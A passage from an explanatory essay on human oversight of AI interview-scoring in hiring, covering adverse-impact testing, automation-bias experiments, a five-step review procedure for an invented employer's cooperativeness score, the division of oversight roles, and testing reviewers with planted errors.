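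The opinion doesn't abolish disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's view, and applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. Former agency leaders have also objected that the department's opinion relies on one by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Experts told Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, that employers should keep testing for adverse impact. That is sensible legal advice, and an employer that wants to treat people fairly has reason to test regardless of what the government enforces.

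### Tests for the cooperativeness score

Where local law allows, the invented employer should ask applicants for their sex, age group, race, first language and any disability on a voluntary form that hiring managers never see. It should then calculate selection rates for each job at the cut-off of 50, and publish the numbers of people along with the ratios. If a job attracts too few applicants from a group, the employer can add later rounds for the same job, but it shouldn't add results from other jobs.

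A test for group errors should also count the people who never receive a score. If 90% of hearing applicants finish the recording but only half of deaf applicants do, a test that looks only at the scores of those who finish will miss most of the problem.

Comparing accuracy takes more people. Suppose the true correlation between the system's scores and colleagues' ratings is 0.30 for native speakers and 0.10 for non-native speakers. The employer would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers can manage this alone, so it is reasonable to expect the vendor to do it across many clients, with separate results for each type of job. For rarer disabilities, the vendor can pay disabled people to take the interview and report where it doesn't work for them.

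If a test finds a gap between groups, the employer can look for the cause. One question may produce most of the gap, or the gap may shrink once transcription errors are corrected. The employer can then drop the question or replace the transcription service, and run the tests again before it uses the new scores. It can't close the gap by adding points to the lower-scoring group's results, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex.

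## Reviewing an individual case

A reviewer who can override a trait score may still accept one she should reject, or reject a sound one because of her own prejudices. Experiments with hiring recommendations have found both problems.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racially biased recommendations. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen CVs in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

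In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants had to favour one group by choosing two of its members and only one from the other.

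The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each group. Strongly biased ones named everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Moderately biased ones copied the racial preferences that three real language models showed when ranking CVs, or reversed them. The results for the well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often participants favoured the white candidates |
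|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Strongly favoured white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Strongly favoured the other group | 9% |

When the jobs were poorly paid, participants also followed the bias. They favoured the white candidates 41% of the time without recommendations, 14% when the recommendations were strongly biased against white candidates, and 85% when they were strongly biased in favour of them.

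The 90% is the share of scenarios in which the white candidates got two of the three places. Each white candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. Even the moderate bias, which is closer to the bias of real systems, produced a ratio of about 0.71. In that condition, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations, so the human check removed almost none of the bias.

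Doubting the AI reduced its influence on participants but did not eliminate it. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status, and some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs, by 13%. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was significant, so an employer shouldn't count on a five-minute test to correct a biased system.

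The participants weren't professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience followed the recommendations much as the others did. A fairer objection is that the candidates were nearly tied, so in any one scenario it was reasonable to let the AI decide between them. The harm appeared only across many scenarios, and each participant saw just four.

### Overriding fair recommendations

A European Commission study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), found much less obedience. The participants were 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The hiring professionals chose between people who had done a timed arithmetic task, and earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums. The bankers chose borrowers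 in a trust game, in which each borrower received triple the loan and decided how much to return.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed this bias. In one example, a man got two plus signs for his gender and a woman got two minus signs.

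The professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take advice from software) rather than automation bias.

The discriminatory model still influenced decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also pushed choices against Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as strongly with either model as without one. A reviewer's decision therefore seems to combine the system's bias with her own.

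*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's public summary, reports that the professionals were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, but omits how rarely they followed either. A reader could easily conclude that they approved whatever the software suggested.

The difference from Wilson's results probably comes partly from the design. Wilson's participants had four minutes to decide between nearly tied options, so a recommendation gave them an easy way to choose. The professionals had already stated which qualities they preferred, and they compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. A hiring manager reviewing cooperativeness scores could be in either position. If she has no opinion of an applicant, she will probably go along with the score, but if she already likes him, she may find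 a reason to override it.

The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the review. About 470 of the invented employer's 1,008 rejected applicants belong in the more cooperative group. A reviewer who reinstated 100 rejected applicants at random would be right about 47 times, so she has to do clearly better than that to show any skill.

### Recruiters at work

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 people on average. The software hides names, photos and gender. It first recommends 100 candidates, whom the recruiter can consider or skip.

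Contacting only the software's top recommendations would have given women an impact ratio of 0.70 relative to men. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves reached 0.81, and those who considered them before searching reached 0.85.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts", but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect differences between the vacancies. A better comparison uses only the vacancies where recruiters considered the list. For those, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top recommendations and 0.79 among the people recruiters picked from the same lists, so recruiters did correct some of the imbalance.

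The ratio measures balance, not accuracy, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. It also compares recruiters' choices with all the available CVs, so a vacancy in a trade where few women work would lower the ratio even without bias. Still, these recruiters couldn't see a candidate's gender on the results page, whereas the European study displayed it prominently. Hiding gender may be one reason the recruiters' own preferences did less harm.

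### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they accept a system's recommendation without looking at the evidence behind it, or accept it even after seeing evidence that contradicts it. Most of the early research concerned aviation and medicine. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes two common explanations: accepting a recommendation saves effort, and people feel less responsible for a result when they share the task with a machine, much as they do when they share it with colleagues. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In one flight-simulator study that the paper cites, crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

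Kupfer and colleagues tested remedies in a hiring task. They gave 93 people, mostly psychology students, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two management jobs, and asked them to choose the best five. For each job, the researchers planted three errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

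One group read a warning that similar systems make mistakes. For the first job, its members opened about 15 pages of detailed ratings on average, compared with 8 in the control group. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants. Out of five possible correct choices, they averaged 4.39 for each job, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. Since everyone did well, there was little room for improvement. The warned group did rate their own decisions more highly, so the warning seems to have made them more confident.

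Another group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Reading this had no significant effect on how much they checked or how well they chose. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may be because they were more careful people.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence someone demands. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme connected some of the words in each set of 16. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The rest had only the exploration tools.

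Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from her willingness to say yes:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes she accepts, and F is the share of false themes she accepts. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A lower c means she accepts themes on weaker evidence.

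Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the decision threshold, c, was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw explanations, than for people who had no help. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who had no help. Knowing more about the task improved participants' sensitivity but did not change their thresholds.

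The same shift would matter a great deal in hiring. Suppose a reviewer judges whether applicants are uncooperative, with d′ at 1 and c at 0.5. She rejects 50% of the uncooperative applicants and 16% of the cooperative ones. If c falls by 0.34, she rejects 63% and 25%. With equal numbers of each kind, her accuracy rises from 67% to 69%, but she wrongly rejects about 60% more cooperative applicants. Word puzzles are very different from interviews, so the real effect in hiring could be larger or smaller.

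### What happens when reviewers see trait scores

These experiments tested how people respond to recommendations, and none directly tested whether reviewers can recognise a wrong personality score. Three studies come close.

In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants saw a dashboard that included personality ratings and could read the chatbot conversations the ratings were based on. But the planted errors concerned job requirements and an academic title, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would notice a mistaken personality rating.

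Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals an "interview score" taken from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews were least willing to rely on AI to judge soft qualities and doubted that it could rate interviews.

The third study used a commercial tool that scores typed interview answers for personality traits, other work-related traits and communication. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) asked technology professionals to assess applicants for a web developer job. They randomly varied whether assessors saw the AI's scores and whether they could infer an applicant's gender from the name. Assessors who saw names but no scores rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and when assessors saw both names and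 scores.

This is good evidence that showing a score can reduce a reviewer's own bias. It doesn't show that she would notice a wrong score, because the researchers measured the gap between men and women and didn't plant errors.

Trait scores may well be harder to challenge than other recommendations. A reviewer can check a CV to see whether a candidate lacks a degree, but no single line in a file contradicts "low cooperativeness". Once she has read that label, she may hear an ordinary pause as reluctance. A reviewer who trusts her own judgement of character may instead override scores freely on a hunch. Both problems seem plausible, so a review procedure has to guard against both.

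The five steps below draw on results from different tasks, and none of these experiments tested them together.

### Step 1: Judge the answers before seeing the score

The reviewer plays each answer, notes what the applicant describes doing, and rates the answer from 1 to 5 against a written description of cooperative behaviour. She should finish rating one answer before she plays the next, because recruiters in the Monash experiment tended to let the first answer influence how they rated the rest. She sees the system's score only after she has finished her ratings.

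Hiding the score achieves little if the reviewer sees only rejected applicants, since she will know that every score was low. The employer can address this by mixing in some applicants who advanced. Adding 50 of them to the 150 files that most need review would add about ten hours of reviewing.

There is fairly good evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 online participants that compared two simple kinds of explanation with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think for themselves. The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) lists several such designs, including a waiting period and hiding the recommendation until the person has made an initial decision.

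Judging first also has drawbacks. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people decide faster and feel more confident when they see the AI's recommendation first. Experts who judge first use its advice less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. That would be a serious loss with a very accurate system, but the invented employer's score provides so little information about any one applicant that a reviewer loses very little by giving it little weight.

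The results from Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci are a better objection to hiding the scores. If seeing the scores made assessors fairer to women, hiding them could leave a reviewer's prejudices in place. The employer can deal with this by having one person correct the transcript and another judge it without the applicant's name, face or voice. In their experiment, hiding names closed the gender gap as effectively as showing the scores.

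The reviewer's rating shouldn't automatically replace the score, because human raters also disagree with each other. When Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters rate the same 100 candidates in the Monash experiment, their ratings correlated at 0.66. At that correlation, two recruiters would put about 27% of candidates on opposite sides of the median. Reviewers should treat a large gap between their rating and the system's score as a reason to look for a fault in one of them.

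### Step 2: Check what went into the score

The reviewer now listens to the answers again while following the transcript. She looks for missing passages and for wrong words that change the meaning, especially a lost "not". She also notes poor sound, an unfamiliar accent or dialect, and any sign that the applicant misunderstood a question because it wasn't in their first language.

The reviewer then checks whether the applicant asked for captions, extra time or another format because of a disability. If the employer didn't provide what the applicant asked for, the reviewer should stop and offer a new interview, because watching the first one, however carefully, can't show how the applicant would have answered given a fair chance.

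Reviewing an individual case is the step with the clearest rationale, because the reviewer can compare the system's input with what the applicant said. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline could similarly check a score against the caller's account. In the Monash experiment, a transcription error could affect the tool's score but not the judgement of a recruiter who listened to the recording.

The weak results from Kupfer's warning are the main reason for caution. Participants warned to check "all relevant information" opened more pages but didn't choose better applicants. A short list of specific faults might work better because reviewers would know what to look for, but the experiment didn't test one.

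### Step 3: Ask what behaviour the score rests on

A cooperativeness score should depend on something the applicant said she did. The reviewer should try to complete a sentence such as "the score is low because, when her colleague asked for help, she…". If the vendor can say only that the applicant used few words associated with teamwork, it has explained how the model calculated the score but has given no reason to think she is uncooperative.

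Explanations help reviewers less than one might expect. The professionals in the European study could see that the generic model was marking women down for their gender, but they followed it as often as the fair one. In Benk and Miller's experiment, thresholds fell furthest when a recommendation came with explanations. A reviewer may take a plausible explanation as further evidence that the recommendation is right, although it shows only how the system reached that recommendation.

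*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations can help, though it acknowledges that earlier experiments found no benefit. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, it found that explanations are more valuable when the task is difficult. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

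For a trait score, the most useful explanation would point to a recorded passage that the reviewer can play and judge for herself. Confidence figures need more care, because a model can assign high confidence to the prediction that trained raters would call an answer uncooperative, even if the applicant is helpful at work.

### Step 4: Look for evidence against the score

Before deciding, the reviewer searches the recording for the best evidence that the score is wrong. For a low score, she looks for times when the applicant helped someone, shared credit or accepted another person's plan. For a high score, she looks for the opposite. If she looked only for reasons to raise scores, she would just become more lenient.

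This resembles what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI. *From Evidence to Decision* describes it as presenting evidence for and against a hypothesis that the person is considering, without necessarily recommending an answer. Benk and Miller's results give this approach some support, because people who explored evidence without a recommendation kept their usual threshold. However, they took much longer (48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation) and weren't significantly more accurate. This step may therefore prevent a shift towards easy rejections, but the results don't show that it makes reviewers better judges overall.

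Asking reviewers to "think critically" is probably not enough. In the experiment that *Engaging with AI* describes, people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which interactive explanations also failed to reduce overreliance. The reviewer should have to produce something specific, such as the timestamp of the strongest evidence she found against the score, or a note that she found none.

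### Step 5: Decide and record the reasons

Whatever the reviewer decides, her reason should come from the file or from facts the applicant has supplied. She can set aside a low score if the input was faulty, the applicant lacked a needed adjustment, relevant facts never reached the system, or the recording contains specific cooperative behaviour that the score doesn't seem to reflect. A general impression that the applicant is nice is not a sufficient reason. To reject someone, the reviewer also has to name something relevant to the job. If the recording contains too little evidence either way, the employer should ask the applicant another question instead of relying on the score.

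Limiting the reasons for an override should reduce the prejudice that Gaudeul and colleagues found, and the professionals they interviewed wanted more guidance on when to override. Some prejudice will remain, because a reviewer can search harder for cooperative behaviour in people she likes. The employer therefore needs to keep her first rating, the system's score, her final decision and the reason for it. With enough cases, the employer can see whether she reinstates people from some groups more readily than others. It should also run the adverse-impact tests on her decisions as well as on the scores.

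The evidence that recording reasons improves decisions is mixed. In Kupfer's experiment, telling people that they would have to explain their choices had no significant effect. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when responsible only for its outcome. On a review form, the question "which answers did you compare with the recording?" may therefore work better than "why is this the right decision?" Even if recording reasons doesn't improve the decision, it gives the applicant something specific to challenge.

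### The applicant who scored 46

In the invented example of the applicant who scored 46, the system gives each of her six answers a score from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. The reviewer rates the answers before seeing any scores.

| Answer | Reviewer's first rating (1–5) | System's score | Score with corrected transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 3 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 57 | 57 |
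| 4 | 4 | 22 | 51 |
| 5 | 3 | 36 | 50 |
| 6 | 3 | 54 | 54 |
| Average | 3.3 | 46 | 53 |

The reviewer rated the fourth answer highly, but the system gave it the lowest score. The question was about a colleague who had asked for help at a busy time, and the reviewer noted that the applicant stayed late to finish the colleague's report with him. She replays the answer and hears the applicant say, "I couldn't leave him to do it alone," but the transcript has "I could leave him to do it alone."

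During the applicant's fifth answer, the microphone cut out repeatedly. She spoke about 250 words, and the transcript contains 60 of them. The reviewer can follow most of what she said because the sound, though faint, was audible.

A check of error rates would catch the fifth answer but miss the fourth. The fourth has one wrong word in 250, an error rate of 0.4%, which is far below the average for most transcription services, yet that word reversed the meaning of the applicant's best example. Reading the transcript alongside the score wouldn't have helped either, because the same mistake produced both the low score and the apparently unhelpful remark, so the two would have matched.

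Next, the reviewer checks what behaviour the low score is based on. For the fourth answer, it was a willingness to leave a colleague on his own, which the applicant never expressed. She then looks for evidence on both sides and finds that the applicant also complained, in the second answer, about a teammate who missed deadlines. She had already considered this when she gave that answer a 3, and she sees no reason to change the score.

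The reviewer has the corrected transcript scored again, and the average rises to 53, which confirms that the faults affected the score. She moves the applicant to the next round because the recording contains a clear example of helping a colleague and no good reason to call the applicant uncooperative. She would have done the same if the new score had been 48. She records her first ratings, the two faults, the deciding passage and both scores.

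The same faults have probably affected other people, including some whose scores were too high. The employer can find failed recordings by comparing the number of words in each transcript with the length of the speech. Lost negatives are harder to find, but the employer can run all 2,400 applicants' recordings through a second transcription service and have someone listen to the passages where only one transcript has a "not".

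## Organising the oversight and measuring whether it works

The reviewer who found the missing "not" could correct one applicant's result, but she couldn't search all 2,400 recordings for the same fault. A technician has to do that, and someone with more authority has to decide whether to hold back the rejection letters in the meantime. An employer therefore has to divide oversight among several people, give each enough time and power, and test whether their work leads to fewer wrong decisions.

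### Who watches what

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, which are real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk in what they notice, decide whether to act, intervene, and monitor again to see whether the intervention worked. For example, a reviewer may notice that half an answer is missing from a transcript, realise that this could have lowered the score, and set the score aside. A technician may notice that non-native speakers' scores have dropped by four points since a software update, work out how many people this pushed below the cut-off, and reverse the update.

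Breaking the work into steps helps because each step fails for different reasons. Training a reviewer to recognise bad sound is pointless if she can't play the recording. If she recognises it but isn't allowed to set a score aside, she needs that authority rather than a better warning light.

In their hiring example, where a system scores recorded interviews for fit with the job, Gaube and colleagues assign the oversight as follows.

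| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Transcription errors, sound quality, accents and dialects in single recordings, with the help of a warning tool | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician (systemic) | Technical benchmarks and shifts in different groups' scores, on a dashboard that flags figures out of bounds | Warn the other overseers and stop the scoring |
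| Compliance officer (compliance) | Problems that the others report | Warn the others, stop the scoring and propose ways to fix unfairness |

The hiring manager is the only one who listens to applicants, but can't stop the system. In the paper's air traffic control example, front-line controllers can disable a malfunctioning system themselves. That seems better for hiring too, because a pause does little harm. If any reviewer could hold all the rejection letters for two days, a false alarm would only make some applicants wait slightly longer for bad news.

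Writing out the roles in the hiring example also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Suppose a fault in one model of phone ruins 24 of the invented employer's 2,400 recordings, so that 60% of their words are transcribed wrongly, compared with 9% in the rest. A reviewer finds two of them, sets both scores aside, and assumes that the technician will notice any widespread fault. But the technician's dashboard shows the average error rate, which has risen only from 9% to 9.5%. He sees no alarm and assumes that the reviewers are handling the occasional bad recording. Both have done their jobs as described, but the other 22 applicants keep scores based on transcripts that are mostly wrong.

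In the example, all the overseers decide for themselves when to intervene, which makes this kind of gap more likely. The employer could instead require that, after two similar faults in one week, the reviewer reports them and the technician searches every recording before any letters go out. The dashboard should count the recordings with more than, say, 25% of words wrong, because they don't show up in an average. The person accountable for every rejection should also be responsible for any problem that nobody else has taken on.

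### What each overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In their view, the first three make her morally responsible for what happens, and the fourth means she also wants to do the job properly.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the workplace routinely disregards. The European Union paper on oversight describes how Poland's employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides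 because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer can check for this problem by asking reviewers when they last overrode a score and what their manager said about it.

Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to know when to act and how. The reviewer can have this without understanding every calculation in the model, but she needs the recording, the transcript, a list of past faults, and some idea of what happens to an applicant after she overrides a score.

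An overseer has self-control if she can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine this. In the Monash experiment, recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, so it would be unwise to have anyone review recordings for eight hours at a stretch. Four reviewers who spent half of each day on the task would need about two and a half weeks to watch all the recordings of the 1,008 rejected applicants in full.

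An overseer has fitting intentions if she is trying to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair score only by inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Performance targets can have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and welfare records and produced debt notices. According to the European Union paper, many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. An employer that judges its reviewers by how quickly it fills vacancies should expect the same result.

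Requiring overseers to explain their overrides is a sensible safeguard, but it can discourage them from overriding. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report each time may let an output stand because she can't think of a good explanation. The employer should keep its record of reasons, but ask for one whether she accepts or rejects the score, so that she can't avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

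*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. This is plausible, and telling reviewers what happened to the applicants they reinstated would be an easy first step towards making the job more satisfying.

An employer can use the four conditions to decide what it should fix, but not as a checklist to prove that oversight works. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer understands enough if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. The employer can tell whether a reviewer meets that standard only by checking whether she catches errors.

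### Recruiters who feel in control

Reviewers' own accounts of whether they are in control may be unreliable. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in recruitment (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they made the decisions themselves, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

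The recruiters' descriptions of their work were less reassuring. They used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for marking answers. They also used it to summarise interviews, and some passed the summaries to hiring managers. One said the full transcripts were available but that people very rarely read them. Another let an AI agent screen CVs and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to the next stage. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did what she told it.

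Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. When a recruiter uses AI summaries and an AI-written rubric to choose between two candidates, the choice is hers, but software has largely determined what she knows about them and what counts as a good answer. Many recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. Management had told some to use it, and others felt they couldn't keep up without it.

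The interviews are good evidence that people can feel in control while checking very little. They can't show how often AI changed who got a job, because the researchers relied on recruiters' own accounts and didn't compare their decisions with and without AI. The sample may also be unusual. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 interviews, and found the other three participants through personal contacts or referrals.

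People who lack control over a system don't always feel in control of it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a simulated drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash, than those who had one. Recruiters may find a loss of control harder to notice because they still make the final choice, even when AI has prepared everything they base it on.

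The invented employer could easily make the same mistake. Its reviewers rate each answer against a written description of cooperative behaviour before they see the score. If the vendor's software generated that description, or if the reviewers read a summary instead of playing the recording, their ratings are no longer independent of the system. People who know the job should write the description, and the employer should check the playback records to see whether reviewers listened.

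Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills they would need to oversee AI. Rating recordings without AI help would give reviewers some practice and also protect their independence.

### Which files to review

Spending three minutes on each of the 1,008 rejected applicants would take about 50 hours, but the reviewer could play only one of each applicant's six two-minute answers and would have a minute left to decide. The applicant who scored 46 had faults in her fourth and fifth answers. A reviewer who picked one answer at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing both.

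In the same 50 hours, reviewers could watch 250 applicants' recordings in full, at 12 minutes each, but the employer would have to choose which 250. The table compares the main options, using the earlier assumptions that scores correlate at 0.30 with true cooperativeness and that about 470 of the rejected applicants belong in the more cooperative group. The comparison also assumes that 5% of rejected applicants would ask for a review, and that they are no more or less cooperative than the rest.

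| Approach | Files | Hours | Wrongly rejected people whose files get opened | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,008 | 202 | 470 | Those that the recording doesn't reveal, and those that tired reviewers overlook |
| Random sample | 100 | 20 | 47 | Most individual errors, and sometimes a rare fault altogether |
| Scores from 45 to 50 | 429 | 86 | 227 | Serious faults that pushed someone far below the cut-off |
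| Review on request | 50 | 10 | 23 | Errors affecting people who don't know about the score or don't ask |

None of these approaches covers the roughly 470 less cooperative applicants who advanced. This gap matters less at a first screening, because those applicants face another interview. If the score decided who got the job, the employer would have to review high scores too.

Reviewing borderline scores catches a much larger share of wrongly rejected applicants when the score is accurate than when it is weak. If the score correlated at 0.90 with true cooperativeness, about 84% of these applicants would be within five points of the cut-off, compared with about 48% at a correlation of 0.30. Someone who scored 30 because the microphone failed has a stronger claim to a review than someone who scored 49 on a clear recording.

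Reviewing a random sample is a good way to find what the other methods miss, but it protects few individuals. The European Union paper objects that organisations review samples after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. The employer can largely avoid this by reviewing the sample before it sends any letters. Rare faults are harder to deal with. If a fault affects 20 of the 1,008 rejected applicants, a random sample of 100 has about a 12% chance of containing none of them. The paper recommends looking more closely at cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making the sample represent different groups. The employer should review every deaf applicant's file, since there may be only three.

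Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could also save time by using a tool to pick out the applicants whose evaluations were obviously fair, leaving fewer to review. This shifts part of the oversight to more software, which can make mistakes too, so reviewers should still check a random sample of the files it clears.

With 50 hours, the hypothetical employer could spend 30 on the 150 files with a known reason for doubt, 12 on 60 files chosen at random from the other 858, and the last eight on 40 people who ask for a review. Mixing in files from applicants who advanced would take some extra time. An employer covered by Article 22 of the GDPR may not have this choice.

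The random 60 would show whether the reasons for doubt were the right ones. If reviewers reinstated nine of them (15%), the best guess would be that they would also reinstate about 120 of the 798 files outside both selections. With so small a sample, the figure could be from about 65 to 210, but even 65 would be a good reason to review more files before rejecting anyone.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

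Managers often judge a review by how many decisions it changes. The European Union paper reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have approved the recommendations automatically, or they may have checked them carefully and usually agreed.

To tell these apart, the employer has to know which scores are wrong, and it can do this by planting errors. The European Union paper describes a version of this test that airport security already uses. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them.

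Suppose the invented employer assembles 400 files with scores below 50. In 360 of them, the transcript is accurate, and several trained raters, working separately, agreed that the answers deserved a low score. In the other 40, the raters thought the answers were clearly cooperative, but the employer damaged the transcripts so that the system would score them below 50. The recordings come from volunteers, so no real applicant's job is at stake, and the employer mixes the files into the reviewers' ordinary work.

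The reviewers override 12 of the 40 wrong scores and 18 of the 360 sound ones. In signal-detection terms, that gives:

hit rate: H = 12/40 = 30%

false-alarm rate: F = 18/360 = 5%

sensitivity: d′ = Z(0.30) − Z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 1.1

A reviewer who overrode scores at random would have a d′ of zero, so these reviewers have some skill. Yet they leave 28 of the original 40 errors in place and add 18 new ones, which raises the total to 46.

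Together they overrode 30 scores, or 7.5%. Other reviewers could reach exactly the same figure with very different results.

| Reviewers who override 30 of 400 scores | Wrong scores overridden | Sound scores overridden | d′ | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 3 | 27 | 0 | 64 |
| The reviewers tested | 12 | 18 | 1.1 | 46 |
| Highly skilled | 28 | 2 | 3.1 | 14 |

A low override rate therefore proves nothing by itself, and neither does a high one.

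With only 40 planted errors in the test, the reviewers' true hit rate could be between about 18% and 45%. That is precise enough to show that the team misses most of the errors, but if four reviewers each saw ten, the employer couldn't fairly rank them. The test also measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of fault the employer planted. It can't show whether they recognise a cooperative person whose answers didn't reveal that trait, because the raters who judged the answers couldn't have known either.

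### When more errors are worth having

The review increased the number of errors from 40 to 46, but the errors are of different kinds. It corrected 12 wrongful rejections and added 18 interviews for people who didn't merit one. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary interview (18 divided by 12).

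If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as an unnecessary interview, the original 40 wrongful rejections count as 160 units of harm. After the review, the 28 that remain count as 112 and the 18 unnecessary interviews add 18, making 130. Reviewing 400 files in full takes 80 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of the 12 wrongful rejections corrected. Some employers will think that too much, but an employer that gains from cheap automated scoring can reasonably pay something to protect the people it scores.

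The answer also depends on how common errors are. If π is the share of scores that are wrong, b the harm of a wrongful rejection and c the cost of an unnecessary interview, the review does more good than harm when

π × H × b > (1 − π) × F × c

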